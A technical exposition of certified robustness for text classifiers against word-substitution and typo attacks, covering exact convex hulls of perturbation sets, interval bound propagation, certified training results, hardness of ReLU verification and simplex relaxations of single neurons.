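We can fix this by requiring that no word change more than once. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen proved the exact form of the hull for a related problem, few-pixel attacks. Each entry of the input has a permitted range, and the attacker may change at most δ entries, each to any value within its range. They measure how far each entry has moved as a fraction of the distance to the limit in that direction, so the fraction is 0 for an unchanged entry and 1 for an entry at its limit. For example, an entry that ranges from −1 to 1 and moves from 0.7 to 0.3 has covered 0.4 of the 1.7 available below it, or about 0.235.

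They prove that the convex hull consists of all points within the permitted ranges whose fractions sum to at most δ. The ranges form a box. The sum condition alone defines a shape with long spikes, where a single entry can use the whole budget and go far outside its range. Intersecting this shape with the box cuts off the spikes.

Over the exact hull, a linear function can fall by at most the sum of its δ largest possible drops, one per entry, while over the spiked shape alone it can fall by δ times the largest drop. In an example from the paper, the function 2y₁ − 3y₂ + 7y₃ equals 3.95 at the original input, and changes to the three entries can lower it by at most 1.4, 3 and 11.55 respectively. If the attacker may change two entries, the exact minimum is 3.95 − 3 − 11.55 = −10.6. The spiked shape gives 3.95 − 2 × 11.55 = −19.15, and the box, which allows all three changes, gives −12. The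 function feeds a small network whose output should never be negative, and only the bounds from the exact hull are tight enough to prove this.

Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen show that the share of the spiked shape's volume outside the hull shrinks exponentially as the number of entries grows, so the shape is an excellent approximation by volume. It still gives poor bounds because a linear function takes its minimum at the tips of the spikes. In their experiments with budgets above four, even the box gave better results, although it is vastly larger than the hull.

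They state that the theorem also applies to word replacement if each word's vector doesn't depend on its neighbours. The permitted range of a word is then the smallest box containing its own vector and those of its substitutes, and the word's fraction is the largest of its coordinates' fractions. The attacker in this model may move up to δ word vectors anywhere within their boxes. A real adversary must choose words from the lists, so the bound remains somewhat loose. Suppose a word has the vector (0, 0), its substitutes have (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and the score is the sum of the two coordinates. Neither substitute changes the score, but the box also contains (−1, −1), which lowers it by 2.

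For averaged embeddings, we can avoid this slack by working with the substitutes themselves. Let μ_ij be the amount of the word at position i that the adversary replaces with substitute j. It is 0 or 1 in a real text, and can also be a fraction in the hull. Three conditions give the exact hull: no μ_ij is negative, the amounts at each position sum to at most 1, and all amounts sum to at most δ. The dilated simplex has no condition on individual positions, which is why it allowed "moving" to be replaced three times.

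The proof that these conditions give the hull is similar to the one in the paper. We show that every vertex of the set is an actual combination of swaps. Suppose some μ_ij is a fraction at a point in the set. If another amount at the same position is also a fraction, we can move a little from one to the other, in either direction, without violating any condition. If it is the only fraction at its position and the budget is not used up, we can raise or lower it slightly. If the budget is used up, the amounts sum to a whole number, so there must be a fraction at another position, and we can trade between the two. In each case the point lies midway between two other permitted points, so it is not a vertex. Every vertex therefore has amounts of 0 or 1 and corresponds to a text within the budget.

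The minimum of a linear score over this hull is therefore exact. Computing it means finding the largest drop that a permitted swap can cause at each position, then subtracting the δ largest of these from the total. In the example with δ = 3, this gives 0.8. The calculation needs only one number per position, even if the hull has millions of vertices.

Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020) had already computed the same minimum by dynamic programming in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*. Their procedure goes through the text word by word and stores, for each number j up to δ, the lowest total so far with exactly j replacements. At each new word, the adversary can reach j replacements by keeping the word, which adds its weight to the stored total for j, or by replacing it, which adds the lowest weight on the word's list to the stored total for j − 1. The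 procedure keeps the smaller result.

In the example, "great" gives a total of 2.0 without a replacement and 1.0 with one. Adding "moving" makes the lowest totals 3.5, 1.7 and 0.7 for zero, one and two replacements. Adding "fine" makes them 4.0, 2.2 and 1.2, with 0.8 for three replacements. The other seven words add nothing. The lowest stored total is the worst-case score, and the amount of computation grows only with the length of the text times the budget. Sorting the drops in score gives the same result because replacing one word doesn't change the drop from replacing another.

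Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen tested their bounds only on image classifiers. They built the bounds into CoVerD, a complete verifier for few-pixel attacks, which splits the task into many smaller ones and solves each by propagating bounds. The new bounds made CoVerD 1.24 to 7.07 times faster on its hardest benchmarks of provably robust images, with a geometric mean of 3.16. The bounds were much less impressive without CoVerD. For one fully connected network that recognizes handwritten digits, they certified 94 of the 97 images that were robust to a one-pixel change. For a convolutional network that classifies colour photographs, they certified none of 61. An exact hull clearly isn't enough with a budget of one, because relaxing the ReLUs can lose far more precision than describing the input does.

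For averaged-embedding classifiers, the dilated simplex is exact when δ = 1, so a verifier can use it without losing precision. For larger budgets the exact hull is not a simplex, and Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen note that the method of Singh and colleagues, which has a tight relaxation for neurons with simplex inputs, does not support the intersection with a box. A verifier must then choose between the dilated simplex with a tighter relaxation of the ReLUs and the exact hull with a cruder one. The better choice probably depends on the budget, since the invented vertices of the dilated simplex may loosen the bounds more than the better relaxation tightens them.

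### A list for every word

Without a budget, the adversary may replace every word at once, as in the experiments of Jia and colleagues. *SAFER* also focuses on this case and calls it the most challenging, since it includes every smaller budget.

Let S_i be the list for position i, including the original word. The reachable word-count vectors are the averages

x = (u_{j₁} + … + u_{j_L})/L, with each j_i chosen from S_i.

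The vectors u_j for the words in S_i span a small simplex. The hull of the reachable points is exactly the set of averages that take one point from each of these L simplices, because the convex hull of a sum of sets is the sum of their hulls. This hull is usually not a simplex. If a text has two words with two options each, and all four options are different words, the four reachable points are the corners of a square. For a ten-word text with eight substitutes per word, the hull can have 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, corners.

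A linear function is nevertheless easy to minimize over this set, because the adversary can choose the worst option at each position separately:

min s(x) = (1/L) · Σ over positions i of (min over j in S_i of w_j).

For the ten-word text, this means looking up 90 weights. In the example, the minimum total is still 0.8, because only three words have harmful substitutes and the adversary could already change all three under the budget of three.

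Jia and colleagues filter candidate substitutes with a language model, so the same word can have different lists in different places. Two texts with the same words in a different order therefore have the same x₀ but may have different perturbation sets, and one may have a certificate when the other does not. When the list depends only on the word, as in *S-GBT*, x₀ and the length of the text determine everything the adversary can reach.

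### Linear classifiers and deeper networks

Except on the dilated simplex, these minima determine whether a classifier without hidden layers is robust. If the minimum is negative for some rival class, the calculation gives a text that the classifier gets wrong: the single worst word, the original followed by k copies of that word, or the text with the most harmful permitted swaps. Certified accuracy, true robust accuracy and accuracy under the best possible attack are therefore equal. On the dilated simplex, a negative minimum may come from a vertex that corresponds to no text, such as the one with minus two occurrences of "moving".

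So a linear classifier is easy to check even against 10³¹ variants of a film review. With ReLUs, even an exact hull may not give an exact answer, because the margin can be positive at every vertex and still be negative at points between real texts.

The linear minima are also useful for deep networks. Many verifiers construct an affine function of the input that never exceeds the network's margin on the perturbation set, then minimize it, and a positive minimum is a certificate. Xu and colleagues call this minimization concretization, and use their dynamic program for it when the adversary has a synonym budget. The algorithm of Singh and colleagues minimizes over the whole simplex, which amounts to finding the smallest coefficient.

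An experiment by Xu and colleagues shows how much the budget matters at this step. They tested a normally trained transformer that classified sentences from film reviews and labelled 82.0% of the unmodified sentences correctly. Their best method verified 65.0% when the adversary could replace one word and 38.7% when it could replace six. A method that passed only an interval for each neuron through the network verified 0.6% at every budget from one to six.

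The same formulas also apply to the first layer of the network, because the input to each of its neurons is an affine function of x. They give the exact minimum and maximum of that input over the perturbation set. In the four-word classifier with vocabulary "a", "great", "film" and "decent", the first hidden neuron has weights 0, 6, −3 and 3. If the adversary may write any text, the neuron's input ranges from −3, for the text "film", to 6, for the text "great".

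If the adversary may only replace "great" with "decent" in "a great film", the first neuron's input ranges from 0 to 1 and the second neuron's from 0 to 0.5. Neither input is negative, so both ReLUs output their inputs unchanged. The network is then linear over the whole perturbation set, and the minimum margin of −0.9 is exact. When the adversary may write any text, the inputs of both neurons can be positive or negative, so a verifier has to account for each ReLU's change in slope at zero.

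## Interval bounds and training for them

A linear score is easy to certify because its minimum over a convex set lies at a vertex. Hidden layers take this shortcut away. In a classifier with one hidden layer, the margin has the form

m(x) = c + Σ aᵢ ReLU(wᵢ·x + bᵢ),

where the sum runs over the hidden neurons and aᵢ is the weight of neuron i in the margin. Each ReLU term is a convex function of x, which means that its graph never rises above the straight line joining two of its points. The neurons with positive aᵢ add up to a convex function and those with negative aᵢ subtract another, so the margin is a difference of two convex functions. Deeper ReLU networks have the same form, with many more linear pieces.

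If every aᵢ were positive, the margin would be convex, and a linear program could find its minimum even if it lay between vertices. For example, the margin |s − 0.5| − 0.08, where s is the share of the word "great", is 0.42 for every one-word text but −0.08 when half the words are "great". If every aᵢ were negative, the minimum would lie at a vertex, so we would only have to check the one-word texts if the adversary could write any text. Trained networks have weights of both signs, so their margins can have many separate low points, and finding one does not rule out a lower one elsewhere.

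### Exact verification is NP-hard

A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists. Katz and colleagues claimed in 2017 that finding a harmful input for a ReLU network is NP-complete, meaning that it is NP-hard and its solutions are easy to check. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), Sälzer and Lange repaired gaps in that proof and showed that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output, when each input may take any value from 0 to 1.

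Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle consists of clauses such as "A or not B or C", and the task is to choose true or false for each letter so that every clause holds. Each letter gets an input xᵢ, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. With a small rearrangement, we can write the network's output as a margin:

m(x) = Σ over letters (½ − |xᵢ − ½|) + Σ over clauses ReLU(1 − t),

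where t adds up the values of the clause's three parts, counting "not B" as 1 minus the input for B. Two ReLUs compute each absolute value. No term is ever negative. The first sum is zero only if every input is exactly 0 or 1, and the second is then zero only if every clause has at least one true part. The minimum margin is therefore zero if the puzzle has a solution and positive if it has none, so anyone who could certify such networks quickly could also solve the puzzles quickly. The first sum is concave and the second is convex, and the difficulty comes from having both.

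The inputs of this network fill a box, whereas word-count vectors lie in a simplex. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) proves that verification is hard, again with one hidden layer and one output, for every input set that contains an open set, roughly a set with some volume. The solid simplex is such a set. The count simplex has no volume, because its entries must sum to 1, but we can replace one entry by 1 minus the sum of the others. This gives a solid simplex with one dimension fewer, so verification is also hard on the count simplex.

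Sälzer and Lange also showed that the problem takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs is bounded, since one can try every on-off pattern and solve a linear program for each. The number of ReLUs is therefore a bigger obstacle than the size of the vocabulary, because each additional ReLU can double the number of patterns, while more words only make the linear programs larger.

Certification can be hard even when an approximate answer is enough. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) considers the smallest change to the input that alters the prediction, measured by the sum of the absolute changes to its entries. It proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a lower bound within a factor of about ln n of this minimum for a network with n neurons. Froese and colleagues point out that the proof for this case requires networks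 of unlimited depth.

Networks that are hard to verify can stay hard when a little random noise is added to their weights. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, about 0.0005, to every parameter. Under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no verifier that always answers correctly can have a polynomial expected running time on all such noisy networks. In the construction, the gap between safe and unsafe networks and the combined effect of the noise both grow in proportion to the number of clauses, so sufficiently small noise almost never closes the gap, however large the network.

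These theorems are about worst-case networks, and Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify. We may therefore still be able to choose a network that suits the verifier. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves even stronger hardness results, but mentions training methods that guarantee efficient verification as a possible way around them. Interval bounds are the simplest tool for such training.

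### Passing intervals through a network

Interval bound propagation (IBP) replaces each number in a network with a lower limit l and an upper limit u. We start with intervals for the inputs and compute each layer's intervals from those of the previous layer. Albarghouthi presents the same idea as interval abstraction.

Take an affine step t = a₁y₁ + … + a_n y_n + b, where each y_k lies between l_k and u_k. The smallest possible t combines the lower limits of inputs with positive weights and the upper limits of inputs with negative weights. The largest t does the opposite. It is convenient to work with the midpoint and half-width of each interval:

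μ = Σ a_k (l_k + u_k)/2 + b,  r = Σ |a_k| (u_k − l_k)/2.

The value t then lies between μ − r and μ + r. A ReLU never decreases when its input increases, so applying it to each limit turns the interval from l to u into the interval from max(0, l) to max(0, u).

Repeating the two rules gives intervals for the class scores. The correct class's lower limit minus another class's upper limit is a lower bound on the margin between them. If this bound is positive for every other class, the text is certified. The calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice. For a convolutional network on film reviews, Jia and colleagues computed the certificates for 1,000 reviews in 5 seconds, while their genetic attack on the same reviews took more than 3 hours.

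Subtracting the scores at the end loses some precision. Suppose the correct score is h + 0.2 and the rival's score is h, where h is a hidden value between 0 and 1. The margin is always 0.2, but the scores' intervals are 0.2 to 1.2 and 0 to 1, and subtracting them gives a lower bound of −0.8. We can avoid this by first subtracting the two rows of the last weight matrix, which cancels h, and then propagating intervals through the result. The film-review classifiers of Jia and colleagues have a single score, so they avoid this problem.

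### Two ways to start

Interval methods start from a range for each input coordinate, so the set of permitted words must first be converted into ranges. For each position in the text, Jia and colleagues take the vectors of the word and its substitutes and find the smallest and largest value in each coordinate. These limits define the smallest axis-aligned box that contains all the vectors. For an averaged-embedding classifier, averaging the lower limits and the upper limits separately over all positions gives the smallest such box around the possible means.

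Huang and colleagues compute interval bounds after the first layer rather than at the input. Their perturbation set is the dilated simplex, which is the convex hull of the original text and all single edits, scaled by the budget. They pass each vertex through the first affine layer and its ReLU, then record each neuron's smallest and largest outputs. These bounds are exact for the simplex because an affine function reaches its extremes at the vertices and a ReLU preserves the order of its inputs.

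For example, suppose two interchangeable words have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a neuron computes z₁ + z₂ − 1. Both words give 0, as does every point on the line between them, so the lower and upper limits from the vertices are both 0. The box around the two vectors is the unit square, with a midpoint of 0.5 and a half-width of 0.5 in each coordinate. This gives μ = 0 and r = 1, so the neuron's interval runs from −1 to 1. The extremes come from the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1), which take one coordinate from each word. With 300 coordinates and nine options per word, the box can have 2³⁰⁰ corners, of which at most nine are the vectors of real words.

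Huang and colleagues had another reason to avoid a box. Their adversary can change only a few words, but a box around all the resulting texts also contains texts in which every word has changed.

When every word has its own list and there is no budget, the worst-case formula for a linear score also gives exact limits in the first hidden layer of an averaged-embedding classifier. Let w be a neuron's weights and S_i the list at position i. The lower limits from the box and from the words themselves are, apart from the neuron's bias,

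box: (1/L) Σ_i Σ_k min over j in S_i of w_k e_jk,
words: (1/L) Σ_i min over j in S_i of Σ_k w_k e_jk,

where e_jk is coordinate k of the vector for word j. The box chooses the worst word separately for each coordinate, so its limit can only be lower. The exact limit requires little more than looking up entries in the stored product of the weight and embedding matrices. A box around the word vectors is more general, since it can also serve as the input to a convolutional or recurrent network, but a pure bag-of-words model doesn't need that generality.

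### What intervals forget

Computing the first layer's intervals from the vertices makes them exact, but IBP can still lose precision in later layers. Consider the same two words, with vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a network with hidden neurons h₁ = ReLU(z₁) and h₂ = ReLU(z₂) and margin h₁ + h₂ − 0.5. Since z₁ + z₂ = 1 at every point between the words, the margin is always 0.5. The vertices give the exact interval for each hidden neuron, 0 to 1. But IBP computes the margin's bounds from these intervals alone, which gives −0.5 to 1.5, so it can't certify the network.

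The two hidden values depend on the same text, and when one rises the other falls, but two separate intervals do not capture this. From the second layer on, both ways of starting therefore treat the neurons as if an adversary could set each one independently. The formula for the half-width r adds up the absolute values of the weights, so in a larger network, changes that would cancel in any real text accumulate instead. This error can grow with each added layer. Huang and colleagues studied only shallow networks and expected the bounds to become looser with depth.

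Computing intervals too early can discard the swap budget in the same way. Suppose each word in a ten-word text contributes 1 to an average, and one swap can lower a single word's contribution to 0. With a budget of one swap, the average is at least 0.9. Averaging the word vectors first and then evaluating the vertices gives exactly this bound. Computing an interval for each position first gives every position the interval from 0 to 1, so the interval for the average is also 0 to 1, as if all ten words could be swapped.

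The formulas of Huang and colleagues use this second order. Their model for film-review sentences applies a convolution to windows of five neighbouring words, then a ReLU, then an average, so it isn't a pure bag of words. Their news classifier does the same with windows of ten characters. The interval for each window allows for the worst edit in that window, and averaging the intervals combines all these worst cases. In an averaged-embedding classifier, the vertices pass through the averaging step before any interval is computed, so the budget still holds in the first hidden layer.

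### Training a network to have tight bounds

Normally trained networks have very loose interval bounds. Certified training includes the bound in the training loss, so the network's weights change to make the bounds tight.

Ordinary training reduces a loss, which is high when the network gives the correct class a low score. For a positive film review with a single score s, the usual loss is log(1 + e^(−s)). If IBP shows that s stays above some limit l for every permitted text, the loss never exceeds log(1 + e^(−l)). Jia and colleagues minimize a mixture:

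(1 − κ) × (loss on the original text) + κ × (upper bound on the loss over all permitted texts).

Suppose s = 2 and l = −1. The ordinary loss is about 0.13, so training on it alone would change the weights little, but the bound is about 1.31. With κ = 0.8, the value they used for film reviews, the mixture is about 1.08. The bound comes from additions, multiplications and maxima, so one can differentiate it with respect to the weights and use the usual optimization methods. Each epoch (one pass through the training data) takes two to four times as long as in ordinary training.

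Imposing the full bound from the start can hinder learning, so Jia and colleagues widen the intervals gradually. For each coordinate φ of the original word's vector, they replace the lower limit l with φ − ε(φ − l), and shrink the upper limit in the same way. The interval grows from a single point at ε = 0, where training is normal, to its full width at ε = 1. For the bag-of-words classifier, ε rises to 1 over 40 epochs while κ rises from 0 to 0.8. Huang and colleagues also start with normal training, then raise the weight of the worst case to 0.75.

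The benefit of the schedule is unclear. The bag-of-words classifier reached 68.8% certified accuracy on 1,000 development reviews when ε and κ both rose gradually. Certified accuracy fell to 46.6% with full-width intervals throughout and only κ rising, but it was 66.3% when κ was also at its maximum from the start. With κ fixed and ε rising, it was 69.8%. The worst combination trains the network almost normally at first, then introduces full-width bounds as κ rises. Perhaps the early epochs produce weights with loose bounds, and the later epochs don't tighten them enough.

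The classifier's pretrained GloVe vectors stay fixed, and the vectors of a word's neighbours may fill only a thin, slanted part of their box. Jia and colleagues therefore draw the box around the outputs of the learned layer that processes each word. Training can then rotate and squeeze the vectors until the box fits them well. With this setup, a convolutional network reached 72.5% certified accuracy on the development reviews. They could not get the same architecture above 52.2% when they drew the box before the learned layer, or when they removed the layer and used the GloVe vectors directly.

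They also measured the width of the boxes, scaling each coordinate by how much it varies over the vocabulary. After certified training, the learned layer reduced the average width for 78.2% of the words that have neighbours, compared with 54.5% after normal training. Both networks had the layer, so most of the improvement seems to come from training it against the bound.

### Film reviews and sentence pairs

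Jia and colleagues tested bag-of-words models on IMDB reviews and on SNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs used for their inference task. They compared certified training with normal training and with data augmentation, which added four randomly altered copies of each training text. Their 2019 results are in per cent.

| Training | IMDB, certified | IMDB, under attack | SNLI, certified | SNLI, under attack |
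|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.8 | 9.6 | 2.3 | 40.5 |
| Data augmentation | 3.5 | 34.6 | 7.7 | 68.5 |
| Certified | 68.9 | 70.5 | 72.7 | 75.0 |

The true robust accuracy lies between the two figures in each pair. For data augmentation on SNLI, this range is more than 60 percentage points wide. We can still rank the methods with certainty on these test texts, because the certified model is robust on at least 72.7% of the SNLI pairs and the augmented model on at most 68.5%. On IMDB the corresponding limits are 68.9% and 34.6%. A stronger attack could lower the augmented models' figures but could not reverse the order.

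Data augmentation does much better under attack on SNLI than on IMDB. The adversary may change only the second sentence of an SNLI pair, which is usually short, so a few random variants cover more of the possibilities. A film review may have hundreds of words, so four random variants are unlikely to come close to the worst one.

Certified training somewhat lowers accuracy on unaltered texts, from 83% to 79% for the SNLI model and from 89% to 81% for a convolutional network on IMDB. The certified IMDB network reached only 86% on its training reviews, less than the normally trained network achieved on unseen reviews. Making the network wider or deeper did not help. Jia and colleagues suggest that better optimization or tighter bounds might help, since a large enough model should be able to fit its training data even with so many permitted variants.

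The attack succeeded against the certified convolutional network mostly where the network's confidence was already low. Before the attack, the network had given the correct class a probability above 70% in only 14% of these cases, compared with 92% for the normally trained network. Successful attacks on the certified network also changed only a couple of words, while those on the normally trained network often needed many changes, such as the 15 in one review where "looked very cheesy" became "seemed supremely dorky".

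The convolutional network had the best certified accuracy on IMDB, 74.2%, so averaging word vectors directly was not an advantage in itself, at least with bounds this simple. A recurrent network had the worst, 63.0%. It passes its bounds through one step per word, so the slack can build up at each step.

### Checking every permitted text

Huang and colleagues chose tasks small enough that they could run the network on every permitted text and compare the methods with the exact results. On SST, a collection of sentences from film reviews, the adversary could replace up to three characters with neighbours on the keyboard, or up to three words with synonyms. On AG News, where the network sorts news items into four topics, the limit was two characters. A single news item could have up to 260,282 permitted texts. Exhaustive checking soon became infeasible at higher limits, whereas IBP needs two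 passes through the network for any limit.

They tried normal training, data augmentation, certified training and adversarial training. Adversarial training uses the HotFlip attack to find harmful edits during training and adds the edited texts to the data. The table gives each network's percentage accuracy on the original texts, under HotFlip and under exhaustive checking.

| Task and test | Normal | Data augmentation | Adversarial | Certified |
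|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST characters, original texts | 79.8 | 79.8 | 79.0 | 74.2 |
| SST characters, HotFlip | 36.5 | 37.8 | 74.9 | 73.1 |
| SST characters, exhaustive | 10.3 | 13.7 | 25.8 | 73.1 |
| SST words, original texts | 84.8 | 85.4 | 85.0 | 81.7 |
| SST words, HotFlip | 71.3 | 72.7 | 76.8 | 77.2 |
| SST words, exhaustive | 69.8 | 71.6 | 74.6 | 76.5 |
| AG News characters, original texts | 89.5 | 88.4 | 90.5 | 87.6 |
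| AG News characters, HotFlip | 75.4 | 77.5 | 85.5 | 87.1 |
| AG News characters, exhaustive | 65.1 | 72.0 | 81.6 | 87.1 |

For typos on SST, adversarial training does slightly better than certified training under the HotFlip attack, but certified training is far ahead under exhaustive checking, at 73.1% against 25.8%. The sentence "you've seen them a million times" has 2,951 variants with up to three typos. In one case, HotFlip failed to change its label from negative to positive, although replacing "seen" with "sern" was enough.

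With synonyms, certified training's advantage over adversarial training nearly disappears. Its accuracy is 1.9 percentage points higher under exhaustive checking, or about 35 of the 1,821 test sentences, but 3.3 points lower on the original texts. HotFlip misses few adversarial examples when each sentence has few variants, so training on the ones it finds works almost as well. The case for certified training is much stronger when the perturbation set is too large to search, as it is for a full-length film review.

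IBP proved very little of the normally trained networks' robustness, but its bounds for the certified network on AG News came very close to the exhaustive result. Certified training therefore made the networks more robust and also let IBP prove more of that robustness.

### Word vectors that keep synonyms together

Interval bounds start out narrower if interchangeable words have similar vectors. Ordinary GloVe vectors reflect which words occur in similar contexts, so synonyms are not guaranteed to be close. Huang and colleagues repeated their synonym experiments with counter-fitted vectors, which are GloVe vectors adjusted to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart. IBP could then verify up to 33.2% more sentences, with the largest gain for a normally trained network and a budget of one word. Robustness under exhaustive checking also improved, but accuracy on the original sentences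 fell slightly.

Some of this gain may depend on the choice of synonyms. The adversary's list came from PPDB, a paraphrase database, and the counter-fitted vectors had been adjusted with word pairs from PPDB and the dictionary WordNet. A defender can legitimately use a known list, but the bounds might tighten less for synonyms from another source. The learned layer of Jia and colleagues also depends on the synonym lists, because training fits it to the boxes around them.

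Later work has made the adjustment part of training the classifier. *Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks* (2022) adds a triplet loss, which falls when a word's vector moves closer to those of its synonyms and further from those of other words. The method changes only the word vectors, whatever layers follow, so it also works with BERT and adds little training time. It should shrink the boxes around lists of synonyms, but its loss contains no bound on the network's output. Later layers can magnify the difference between two very close synonyms enough to give them different labels, so short distances alone do not certify the classifier.

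## The exact convex hull of one neuron over a simplex

Interval bounds treat the hidden neurons as if an adversary could set each one independently. We can account for their dependence on the same text by bounding each neuron's output with functions of the word-count vector x.

The lower bounds for a ReLU are simple because its output is at least zero and at least its input. In the earlier example, with h₁ = ReLU(z₁), h₂ = ReLU(z₂) and z₁ + z₂ = 1, the margin h₁ + h₂ − 0.5 is therefore at least z₁ + z₂ − 0.5 = 0.5. This bound is exact, whereas intervals gave −0.5. The upper bounds are harder, and a verifier needs them for every neuron that lowers the margin.

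### The triangle relaxation and the convex barrier

Let t = w·x + b be the input of a neuron in the first hidden layer and y = ReLU(t) its output. Here w is the neuron's row of the stored product WE, so it has one entry per word. If t lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u, the triangle relaxation allows every pair (t, y) with

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ t,  y ≤ u(t − l)/(u − l).

The last bound is the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). Ehlers proposed this relaxation in 2017, and many papers call it Planet. It is the convex hull of the ReLU's graph between l and u, so no convex set of pairs (t, y) that contains the graph is tighter. If l and u have the same sign, the ReLU is linear between them and needs no relaxation.

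The triangle bound can be loose because it depends on x only through the ReLU's input t. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) uses the maximum of two numbers between 0 and 1 as an example. A network can compute it as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Here t = x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the triangle's upper bound on the ReLU is (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. At x₁ = x₂ = 1, this allows the network's output to be as high as 1.5, although the true maximum is 1. The triangle allows the ReLU's output y to be 0.5 at t = 0 because it averages the points at t = −1 and t = 1. Those points come from the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0), whose average is (½, ½), not (1, 1). A relaxation that uses x₁ and x₂ separately can add the bound ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂, which lowers the upper bound on the network's output to exactly 1.

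Most fast verifiers up to 2019 relaxed each activation separately, given limits on its input. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) put these methods into one framework and showed that, for ReLU networks, none can give tighter bounds than a linear program that uses all the triangles at once. The same limit applies to methods based on the Lagrangian dual, which penalize violations of the network's equations instead of enforcing them. Salman and colleagues called this limit the convex relaxation barrier.

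They then used more than 22 CPU-years of computation to measure how much it matters. They trained one handwritten-digit classifier, with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, on attacks that could change each pixel by up to 0.1. Against changes of that size, the linear program certified 38.4% of the test images, but an exact solver with a one-hour time limit showed that at least 65.6% were robust. For a network of the same shape trained to have good relaxed bounds, the figures were 82.8% and 85.6%. As with interval bounds, training can make up for much of a relaxation's looseness, but this doesn't help with verifying a network trained in some other way.

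The barrier applies only to methods that relax the activation separately from the affine step before it. Salman and colleagues note this and name relaxing the two together as one way past the barrier.

### The theorem

For inputs in a simplex, relaxing them together turns out to be surprisingly easy. Let σ be a convex activation function, such as the ReLU or its smooth relative SoftPlus, log(1 + eᵗ). Singh and colleagues proved that the convex hull of all pairs (x, y) with x in the solid simplex and y = σ(w·x + b) consists of the pairs with x in the solid simplex and

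σ(w·x + b) ≤ y ≤ σ(b) + Σ x_i (σ(w_i + b) − σ(b)).

The upper bound means that a neuron's output for a nonempty text is at most the average of its outputs for the one-word texts made from each of its words, weighted by each word's share of the text. The neuron outputs σ(w_i + b) for a text that contains only word i, and σ(b) for the empty text. The word shares x_i of a nonempty text sum to 1, so the σ(b) terms in the bound cancel and leave Σ x_i σ(w_i + b).

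In the four-word classifier from earlier, the first hidden neuron outputs 0 for "a", 6 for "great" and 0 for "film". Its output for "a great film" is at most the average of these three values, which is 2. The true output is 1, and the triangle relaxation, with limits −3 and 6, gives an upper bound of about 2.67.

The proof needs only the definition of convexity. Write g(x) = σ(w·x + b) and call the upper bound p(x).

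1. Any x in the solid simplex is a weighted average of the vertices, with weight x_i on the vertex for word i and the remaining weight on the origin. Since g is convex, its value at an average is at most the average of its values, which is p(x). So g(x) ≤ p(x), and every point of the neuron's graph satisfies the two inequalities. It also follows that g takes its largest value at a vertex.
2. The points above a convex function form a convex set, and so do the points below an affine function. The set that the inequalities describe is therefore convex. It contains the graph, so it contains the graph's hull.
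3. Take any point (x, y) in the set. The point (x, g(x)) is on the graph. The point (x, p(x)) is a weighted average of the graph's points at the vertices, because p and g agree there. Both belong to the hull, and (x, y) lies on the line between them, so it belongs to the hull too.

Singh and colleagues instead check that every linear function α·x + βy has the same maximum over the graph as over the set. If β is positive, the function is convex in x on the graph, so its maximum there occurs at a vertex, where the upper bound equals the neuron's output. If β is negative, the maximum over the set lies on its lower boundary, which is the graph. If β is zero, the function doesn't depend on y. This argument is closer to how a verifier uses the result, since a verifier minimizes linear functions over the relaxation.

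For a ReLU and a vocabulary of v words, describing the convex hull takes v + 4 inequalities: v + 1 for the solid simplex, two lower bounds and one upper bound. The triangle relaxation also needs v + 4, and the two differ only in the coefficients of the upper bound. Computing the hull's coefficients takes one pass over the entries of w.

The theorem holds for any simplex after a change of variables to the standard one. If an adversary may add k words to a text, each vertex is the original text followed by k copies of one word, and p averages the neuron's outputs for those texts. The hull is also exact for the dilated simplex, but it cannot remove the slack in the simplex itself.

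The upper bound requires σ to be convex. The logistic sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), is concave for positive t. If two words give inputs of 0 and 4, the outputs are 0.5 and about 0.98, which average 0.74. A text that contains both words equally has input 2 and output 0.88, so the average is not an upper bound. *Tightening convex relaxations of trained neural networks* (Carrasco and Muñoz, 2024) derives the hull for such S-shaped functions when the inputs fill a box, but the formula is recursive and can't be evaluated from the corner values alone.

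### A worked example and the surrounding square

Singh and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a two-word example in which w = (2, 1) and b = −1.25. The neuron's input is −1.25 at the origin, 0.75 for the first word and −0.25 for the second. For a text made of both words in equal parts, x = (½, ½), the input is 1 + 0.5 − 1.25 = 0.25, so the true output is also 0.25.

The outputs at the three vertices are 0, 0.75 and 0, so the simplex relaxation's upper bound is 0.75x₁, or 0.375 at this point. The triangle relaxation, with limits l = −1.25 and u = 0.75, has an upper bound of 0.75 × (0.25 + 1.25)/2 = 0.5625 at the same point.

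*Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (Anderson, Huchette and colleagues, 2018) describes a third candidate, the exact hull of a ReLU neuron whose inputs range over a box. To use it here, we have to enlarge the simplex to the unit square, which adds the corner (1, 1), where the neuron outputs 1.75. The resulting upper bound is the smaller of 0.75x₁ + x₂ and 1.75x₁.

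| Upper limit on the output | at (½, ½) | at (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.25 | 0 |
| Simplex relaxation | 0.375 | 0 |
| Triangle relaxation | 0.5625 | 0.375 |
| Hull over the square | 0.875 | 0 |

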